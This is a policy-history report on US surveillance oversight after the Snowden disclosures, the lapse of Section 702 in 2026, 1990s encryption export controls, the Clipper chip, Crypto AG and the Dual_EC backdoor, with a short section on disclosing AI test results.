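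### What changed after the 2013 disclosures

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member federal body, created on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, that can read classified files and publish reports. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's phone-records programme. Officials had credited the agency's surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. The board examined 12 cases in which officials said the phone records had helped, and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In one case the records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

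Three members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and wanted to end it, while two thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. The board's finding on value was more important, because no outsider could have made it. A court can interpret a statute without seeing the case files, but only someone who reads them can check whether officials are exaggerating a programme's successes. Six months later, the board judged Section 702 valuable and its core lawful, so its members were not hostile to surveillance in general.

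In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the board's majority on the law. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the judges held that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if everybody's phone records were relevant to an investigation. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring the case because the first leaked document was a court order to a division of Verizon, the ACLU's phone company. Two years earlier, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications.

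Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 with the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular target. The agency abandoned this system too by early 2019, after phone companies had repeatedly sent it records it wasn't entitled to. The system had cost about $100 million and produced two unique leads.

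The act also made the surveillance court less one-sided. Judges must consider appointing an outside advocate, called an amicus curiae, when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but can decide that one isn't appropriate. The advocates have security clearances and can argue for privacy, but they don't represent the person under surveillance and have no automatic right to appeal. Since 2024, an advocate has had to take part in each annual review of Section 702, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). An advocate in 2006 could at least have raised the obvious objection to the government's reading of "relevant".

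Another part of the act requires the director of national intelligence to review the court's major opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as possible. This addresses secret law directly, because officials can black out targets and methods while leaving the judges' interpretation of the law readable.

Companies gained a limited right to publish how many orders they receive. After several sued, the government agreed in 2014 to let them report figures in broad bands, and the 2015 act set the bands' widths from 100 to 1,000. The narrower bands combine several kinds of order. The lowest band starts at zero, so a company that reports "0–499" may have received anywhere from no orders to 499. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost its appeal in 2023. The reports give customers a rough idea of scale, but they don't show what the government asked for or whether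 the company objected.

### Section 702 after its lapse in June 2026

The number of Section 702 targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). In 2024 Congress extended the law for two years and widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Senate that the law now covers a "dizzying range" of companies (Goitein (2026)). The government assured the oversight board's staff that it was applying the new definition narrowly. Outsiders can't check this because the type of company that prompted the change is classified.

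The law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democratic support for renewal had collapsed after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March, and existing directives remain in force until they expire.

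If the law behind a directive lapses, companies can still challenge the directive in the surveillance court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. In support, the Congressional Research Service cites a 2008 ruling against Yahoo over a directive issued under the Protect America Act, which expired while the case was under way. That ruling still limits what companies can argue after a lapse.

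The March ruling is secret. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov, 2026) cites two anonymous sources, one of whom said the judge had raised concerns about the filtering tools that agencies use to sift through the raw data. In an April letter released by Senator Wyden's office, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked officials to publish the ruling within 15 days. The officials did not, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they also missed a legal deadline of 13 September. In 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the equivalent ruling on 12 September (ODNI, 2025).

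On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for the document. The office had agreed in October to speed up the group's request but then stopped replying, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). Missing the deadline for publishing major opinions carried no automatic penalty, so publication evidently depended on officials' willingness to comply.

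The delay affected the debate over renewing Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and asked that officials be required to get a court order before searching Americans' communications.

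Both sides can cite the published figures. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839 in a year. The fall since 2022 is large enough to suggest that the reforms worked, unless the FBI was also counting a smaller share of its searches. Goitein testified that the bureau had failed to track all its searches. If agents use a filter to find an American's messages and the FBI doesn't count that as a search, the totals are too low. The unpublished ruling may show how serious this problem is.

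### The oversight board with one member

The oversight board could once have read the ruling and given Congress an independent opinion of it. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, so the board lacked a quorum.

Two of those members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Walton, who had ruled against Yahoo in 2008, found their removal unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeal was then put on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). That decision came on 29 June 2026, and Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarises it as giving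 presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The board members' chances now look poor, though their case still appeared to be open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them.

The board still publishes reports. Williams explains that, shortly before losing its quorum, it adopted a policy that allows staff reports to be published as long as one member remains. On 2 April 2026 it released a staff report that praised Section 702. At the time, Congress faced an April deadline for renewing the law, and it later moved that deadline to June.

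The report found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on Section 702 information from the NSA, and that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. But no quorum of the board voted on the report, and it included no dissent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dismissed it as a solo publication by Williams.

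The comparison with 2023 supports part of that criticism. Tucker reported that a full board was sharply divided that year, and that its Democratic majority recommended court approval before officials read Americans' communications, despite the Biden administration's opposition. Readers could weigh the majority's argument against the dissenters'. The 2026 figures may be just as accurate, but nobody with the same access and a different view has tested the conclusions.

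### Evidence on trust and self-censorship

Several researchers treated June 2013 as a natural experiment because millions of people learned about the surveillance within days. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

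The timing fits self-censorship, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some decline would have followed anyway. Page counts also don't identify readers, so Penney could not tell whether people stayed away because they were anxious or because they had lost interest.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker and first released in 2014, compared the popularity of 282 Google search terms in 11 countries before and after the disclosures. People rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble or cause embarrassment. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index. That is a much smaller effect than Penney's, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Google's index shows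 relative popularity, not the number of searches. The news also reached all 11 countries, so none could serve as a control.

Together, the studies make some self-censorship likely. They are weaker evidence about its size, and neither shows how long it lasted.

Surveys by the Pew Research Center give a more direct view of opinion, from national samples of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 adults.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
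| --- | --- | --- |
| Has anti-terrorism policy done too little to protect the country, or restricted civil liberties too much? | October 2010: 47% too little protection, 32% too much restriction | July 2013: 35% and 47% |
| Do you approve of the government's collection of phone and internet data? | July 2013: 50% approve, 44% disapprove | January 2014: 40% and 53% |
| Do you trust the government in Washington always or most of the time? | January 2013: 26% | October 2013: 19%; February 2014: 24% |

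Opinion on surveillance shifted by 9 to 15 points, while trust in government as a whole hardly changed once the October 2013 government shutdown was over. The disclosures can't explain the whole shift, because the respondents were different in each survey and the first pair of surveys were nearly three years apart. The shift didn't last. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, 56% were again more worried about too little protection, and only 28% about civil liberties.

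In a smaller Pew survey of 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15, 34% of those who had heard of the programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide their information from the government. Such answers may overstate what people did.

### The agencies' case that the disclosures did harm

Intelligence officials argued that Snowden's disclosures went far beyond a questionable programme and harmed intelligence work. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in January 2014 that terrorists were changing how they communicated and that the United States had lost foreign sources and partners. In 2016 he said the disclosures had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. A House Intelligence Committee report that year put the number of documents Snowden took at 1.5 million and found that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

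Some of this is easy to believe. A target who learns that the NSA can read messages on a service has good reason to stop using it, and the leaked files included operations against foreign governments that raised no question about Americans' rights. The encryption claim is also plausible, since internet companies encrypted more of their traffic after 2013. But that encryption also protected customers from criminals and foreign spies.

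The public can't judge the total damage from the disclosures, because the damage assessments are classified. Officials disagreed about how severe it was. Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed their methods but that he did not think the sky was falling. A 2014 study by Flashpoint, a security company, found little sign that the disclosures had changed jihadists' use of encryption, though it covered only what the company could observe online.

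The harm also depends on which secret is disclosed. Disclosing how the NSA enters a foreign network can end an operation overnight. The legal interpretation of Section 215 was a different kind of secret. The government declassified court opinions about it within months, and Congress then debated the programme for two years. PRISM's legal basis and general method have also been public since 2013. The number of Section 702 targets has nevertheless almost quadrupled, and officials still describe the programme as one of their most valuable sources. It might have been even more valuable if targets knew less about it, but it has clearly remained useful with its rules public.

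## Encryption export controls and the Clipper chip

Until the 1990s, the US government licensed exports of encryption as if it were a weapon. Although the licensing system was public, the NSA's advice on which products to approve was secret. The government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, which allowed American internet companies to build strong encryption into products they sold worldwide after 2013.

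### Who licensed encryption

Americans could use any encryption at home. A company usually needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, because encryption was on the US Munitions List with missiles and tanks. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study Congress requested, explains why companies preferred to deal with the Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds, and a company could challenge its decision before a judge. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on very general grounds, and made decisions that no court would review.

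The State Department also decided which products could move to Commerce's list, with strong guidance from the NSA. The controls helped the NSA because they slowed the spread of encryption it couldn't read and because each application showed the government in detail how a product worked.

The NSA encouraged companies to discuss products with it while still designing them. By the time a company applied formally, it usually knew what it had to change, so a decision took only a few weeks. Companies complained of long delays because they counted the earlier talks, whereas the NSA counted only the time after the application arrived. The agency would not promise approval in advance. If officials refused, their reasons might be classified, and the company had no independent body to appeal to.

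Some of the policy was not in the regulations. Officials usually let the foreign branches of American companies use stronger encryption, but never made this a written rule. They also controlled software that contained no encryption if customers could plug in their own, although the regulations didn't mention such products. One company told the National Research Council that its government contacts had expected quick, "rubber-stamp" approval for software to communicate with its own foreign offices, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

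In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced a bill to relax the controls. The House Intelligence Committee removed it from a larger export bill after the NSA lobbied heavily against it, according to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

### What a 40-bit limit meant

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on easier export rules for mass-market software that used either of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. RSA, a different kind of encryption used to exchange keys, had a separate limit of 512 bits. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the Federal Register, the government's official journal for regulations, and could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably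 a political compromise.

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for one with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every key would take about 15 days. On average the right key turns up halfway through, and the student found it in eight days.

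Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key. The table compares three key lengths at the same search speed, including the 56 bits used by the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES).

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

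Many computers can share a search, so a 56-bit key was less safe than it looked. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. Sharing the search isn't enough to find a 128-bit key, because a billion of the student's computers would still need about a million times the age of the universe.

Even encryption with 40-bit keys worried the NSA. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) points out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If many people used even weak encryption, the equipment could not sort their messages in time.

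The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products at home. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions was expensive. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, but far more Americans used the 40-bit version because they could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption everywhere, and users had to replace a component to get anything stronger.

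The controls slowed the spread of encryption. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. But major foreign powers already had strong ciphers of their own, so the controls were least effective against the governments whose communications the NSA probably most wanted to read.

### How the controls weakened

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book,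 apparently because it expected to lose a fight over press freedom.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, got a court to consider the free speech question directly. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a violation of constitutional rights. Bernstein therefore sued under the First Amendment. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech, and then that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

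In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) found that the rules required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. She based her decision on programmers' use of source code to express ideas, and did not hold that all software is speech.

The ruling was never a secure precedent. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. When the government changed its rules in January 2000, it argued that nothing was left to decide. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls a 1997 district court decision in Bernstein's favour the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges.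 An AI developer citing it against an export order would also have to explain why model weights, which nobody can read as text, express ideas as source code does.

President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. This changed less than companies had hoped because the licensing staff moved too, and a new system of interagency review effectively gave the FBI and the NSA a veto, according to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown how quickly a 56-bit key could be cracked.

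In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change its own rules to much the same effect. Under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, key length no longer mattered much. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation that let the administration keep control it would have lost under a new law. They attribute it mainly to online commerce, which needed encryption, and to programmers around the world who shared source code that no government could easily control. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security.

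The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) shows that the government still required a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. Most companies could now export strong encryption after submitting it for review, so the NSA could still study new products, though it had lost most of its power to weaken them.

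### The flaws that surfaced in 2015

Many programmers left the export-grade ciphers in their software after 2000 so that it would still work with older systems. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the ciphers it supports, and the two agree on one. In theory a modern browser would never choose an export-grade cipher, so keeping them seemed harmless.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection, for instance on a public wireless network, changed the browser's opening message to ask for export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this weak key even though they had not asked for it (CERT Coordination Center, *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)*, 2015). The attacker could then break the key and read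 or change the traffic.

Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that some popular server software reused a single 512-bit export key until someone restarted the software. An attacker could break that key with about $100 of rented computing power and then use it repeatedly, whereas breaking a new key for every connection would have been impractical.

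Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to the attack. According to the researchers' announcement, carried by Vulners, the NSA's website was among those that still offered export-grade keys.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without FREAK's bug could be at risk.

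In *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, the cryptographer Nadia Heninger reports that 10% of popular websites were vulnerable to the FREAK attack and 8% to Logjam. A third attack, DROWN, affected 25% of them in 2016. The old ciphers existed only because the government had required weaker encryption for export, and by 2015 anyone with a little money could exploit that weakness. Programmers share the blame, because they had 15 years to remove the ciphers.

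### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative whose calls the government could decrypt. AT&T agreed to use the new design, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The company recalled the DES model. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) recounts the deal from inside AT&T, where Blaze was a young researcher. He and his colleagues learned of it from the New York Times.

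The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Its use was voluntary, but companies could export products containing it freely. The system relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key:

1. The government gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key, then split the key between two agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
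3. Each chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the permanent key.
4. Police who intercepted the call sent the serial number to the two agencies, combined their halves of the permanent key and used it to unlock the temporary one.

The Clipper chip encrypted conversations with Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The NSA classified the design, partly to protect techniques it used in military ciphers and partly to stop anyone from building compatible devices without police access. But this left buyers unable to check whether the cipher was strong or whether the NSA had hidden another way to decrypt conversations.

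### What two reviews of the chip found

To reassure buyers, the government invited 11 outside experts to examine Skipjack. Six declined the invitation, which required security clearances and allowed reviewers to publish their conclusions but not the design.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher in the next 30 to 40 years. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so if computing costs halved every 18 months, an exhaustive search for a Skipjack key would cost as much in 36 years as a search for a DES key did in 1993. They found no shortcut and concluded that Skipjack would remain strong even if its design became public.

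The five experts had about five weeks to review Skipjack. Dozens of NSA evaluators had already worked on it, many for at least a year, so the experts mostly reviewed the NSA's process and added some tests of their own. NSA staff helped program the tests and run them on the agency's supercomputer. The experts were not entirely independent either, since one worked at AT&T on the phone device that would contain the chip.

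Their main conclusion has nevertheless held up. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and within months outside cryptographers found a theoretical attack on a version with 31 of its 32 steps. That left a thin security margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

The NSA gave Matt Blaze samples of a newer card with the same escrow system and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. He had no security clearance, so he couldn't study Skipjack, but he could test how the card prevented users from blocking police access.

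A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid access field. It could not check the serial number or the encrypted key in that field, because it didn't have the other chip's permanent key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum calculated partly from the temporary key. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could try random fields until the card accepted one. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but police who intercepted the field would get nothing useful from it.

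| | Five experts, 1993 | Matt Blaze, 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The secret design, NSA staff and test records | A working card |
| Conditions | Clearance required; could publish conclusions only | No clearance; could publish everything he found |
| Result | No practical way to break the cipher | A way to use the cipher without police access |
| Could not assess | The escrow system, parts of which the government was still designing | The cipher |

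Without a clearance, Blaze could not have ruled out a hidden weakness in Skipjack. The five experts might have noticed the short checksum if they had reviewed the finished system, but they had postponed that work to a later report. Their finding of no weakness in Skipjack was accurate, but it covered only one component, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for approval of the whole chip.

NIST (1994) replied to Blaze that the government had met its basic design objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. This was true for people who used the chip as intended. But the NSA had kept the cipher secret partly to prevent anyone from using it without police access, and Blaze had bypassed that access without learning how the cipher worked.

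Blaze was not fully independent, since he relied on the NSA for the card and his employer, AT&T, sold the phones. Some AT&T executives were unhappy about his paper, but managers at Bell Labs, the company's research arm, defended his right to publish. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

The flaw probably didn't kill Clipper. Blaze thought the scheme would have failed anyway, because software could encrypt calls more cheaply, criminals had no reason to choose a product the police could unlock, and the store of keys would have attracted thieves. AT&T was the only company that built a complete product around the chip.

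In 2011 he added that the police had managed well without key escrow. Investigators encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting evidence. That argument is much weaker now, because by 2025 encryption was defeating investigators in more than a quarter of wiretaps. Officials in the 1990s gave their warning too early, but the problem they predicted did arrive.

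### The National Research Council's study

In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study of encryption policy. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, chose 16 people from industry, universities and former government posts to conduct it. The vice-chair was a retired general, and one member had retired from the NSA. Another member was Martin Hellman, an inventor of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Thirteen members got security clearances and received classified briefings.

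Their report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), has no classified section. The cleared members agreed that officials needed the secret details to decide specific cases, but that those details mattered little to the general policy. For example, the briefings covered the intelligence activities of particular countries. An official dealing with one of those countries needs to know which one it is, but someone deciding how freely companies should sell encryption only needs to know that some countries are friendly and others aren't.

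The committee was responding to officials' familiar claim that "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". Bobby Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, had written in 1982 that the details explaining why information must stay secret are often more sensitive than the information itself. By his reasoning, the public could never check the officials' claim. The committee's cleared members checked it on the public's behalf. After hearing the secret arguments, they still recommended looser export controls, open congressional debate and encryption designs that outsiders could examine.

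The committee's members could not be certain that the agencies had told them everything. Several had worked with those agencies for years and heard nothing that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had every reason to present their best evidence for controls. These are good reasons to think the committee heard the case for controls, but weaker reasons to think it heard about embarrassing facts, such as any covert weakening of commercial products, which the agencies had no reason to volunteer.

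Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy from the panel's work, and the controls lasted more than three years longer. Pressure from industry and Congress probably did more to end them. But many opponents of the controls had expected a panel with so many former officials to support the administration, so when the panel disagreed, the administration's appeal to secret knowledge became harder to believe.

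### Whether the same reasoning applies to AI tests

In 1996 the technology in dispute was already public, so anyone could read about strong ciphers or work out how long it would take to break a 40-bit key. People disagreed mainly about how to weigh privacy and trade against intelligence gathering, and they could debate this without knowing whose messages the NSA was reading.

People may disagree about what a frontier model can do. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, some of the most important evidence was in unpublished assessments by the NSA and CAISI.

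Inman's objection is also stronger for AI. A full record of a model breaking into a network proves that the model is dangerous and shows others how to repeat the attack. Even a brief statement can reveal too much. If officials announced that a model had found a flaw in a particular cipher, attackers would know where to look.

Many results are less sensitive than that. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, has published how often models broke into its test networks but not the steps of the attack. Such figures help the public judge how serious a risk is and are of little use to attackers. The committee's reasoning applies most easily to the rules around the tests, which people can debate without seeing any results.

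When results must stay secret, a panel with cleared members could report whether the evidence supports the government's decision, as the committee did in 1996. The Skipjack review suggests that such a panel should examine the complete system and run tests the agency did not design. The panel would also have to work faster than the committee, whose last clearance came through about five months after its first meeting. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that. Members would therefore need their clearances before a dispute began.

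## Secret weaknesses in encryption: Crypto AG, Dual_EC and the findings of December 2026

Anyone who bought exported American encryption in the 1990s could find out how weak it was, because the government published the limit on key length. Customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG had no such warning. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and sold governments cipher machines that the two agencies could break.

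### Crypto AG and its hidden owners

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had supplied cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951 he reached an informal agreement with William Friedman, then the leading American codebreaker, to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. The CIA later paid him to keep to the agreement. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND bought the firm for $5.75 million and used a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their ownership.

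Crypto AG's machines concealed a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that should have looked random. The NSA influenced the design so that the stream contained patterns its analysts could exploit. The agencies still had to intercept each message, but the patterns could cut the time needed to break it from months to seconds. The company sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weak ones to most other customers.

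More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. For part of the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never became customers, so the operation did not capture the messages of the two governments Washington most wanted to spy on.

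Only Crypto AG's chief executive and a handful of others at the firm knew about the weaknesses, and most engineers and salespeople were unaware of them. Good engineers threatened the secret because they kept trying to improve the product. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer hired the next year, designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. The factory had built 50 machines using the cipher before managers intervened.

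Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He did not know who owned his employer. The BND supplied the $1 million that freed him, then sold its share of the company to the CIA because it feared exposure. Bühler told his story to Swiss journalists, the Baltimore Sun described the rigging in 1995, and the Swiss police investigated but found no proof. Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying. The CIA owned the company until 2018.

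Proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on a leaked CIA history of the Crypto AG operation and a similar German account. According to the CIA history, Kaspar Villiger, a Swiss defence minister in the 1990s, had known who owned the company, but he denied this.

### What the Swiss parliament found

The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, a small committee that oversees the intelligence services, published its findings that November. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service obtained the technical details it needed to read messages from those machines itself, and later cooperated with the Americans.

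The delegation considered this cooperation lawful, because Swiss law let the service work with foreign agencies to gather intelligence about other countries. Its main criticism concerned political control, because the heads of the service had kept the arrangement from the ministers responsible for them. The government as a whole learned of it only in late 2019, shortly before the press did. The delegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions.

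That conclusion was damaging because Crypto AG had used Switzerland's neutrality to win customers. Elected ministers never got to decide whether the intelligence was worth the risk to the country's reputation, or to the Swiss employees who travelled to places like Tehran without knowing that the encryption they were selling had been deliberately weakened.

### How Dual_EC could be predictable

The weakness in Dual_EC was in a public standard, so it required no secret owner. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and it usually gets them from a generator, a procedure that turns one secret starting number into a long sequence. Anyone who learns the generator's internal number, called its state, can calculate every number it will produce next, and therefore the keys made from them.

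In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added to make other points, so multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it together. Each round of the generator has two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by the state and releases most of the result as output.
2. It multiplies P by the state and uses the result as the next state.

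Ordinary numbers show the problem. Suppose Q is 7, P is 21 and the state is 5. The output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. An observer sees only 35. If she knows that P is three times Q, she can multiply 35 by 3 to get the next state, 105, and then predict every later output.

With ordinary numbers, anyone can divide 21 by 7 to get 3. On a large elliptic curve, multiplying is easy, but no publicly known method can find the number that links two points in a reasonable time. Such a number always exists for these points, and the person who chose them could easily have known it by picking one point and a secret number and calculating the other point. The generator also drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker who knows the number has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

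The NSA had supplied the points, and the standard did not explain how the agency chose them. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, replied by email that Q was in essence a public key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating it another way and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST released the email ten years later.

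### The warning, the documents and the RSA contract

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, gave a short conference talk explaining the trick. They chose their own points and showed that about 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. They did not accuse the NSA of doing the same.

The standard let developers generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but a product had to use the NSA's points to get the government's security certification. Dual_EC was far slower than the other three generators, so many cryptographers assumed nobody would choose it.

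The security company RSA had chosen Dual_EC in 2004. RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to add encryption to their products, and kept it as the default for six years after the talk.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial encryption easier to break. The Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. NIST within days advised people to stop using it, and RSA told its customers the same.

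That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year, under a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products, and said it had trusted the NSA's role in the standard. The denial concerned what RSA knew and intended, and did not rule out a payment. Both accounts could be true if the NSA paid for a default setting without explaining why it wanted one. That explanation is harder to reconcile with RSA's inaction after 2007, when the possible back door was public knowledge.

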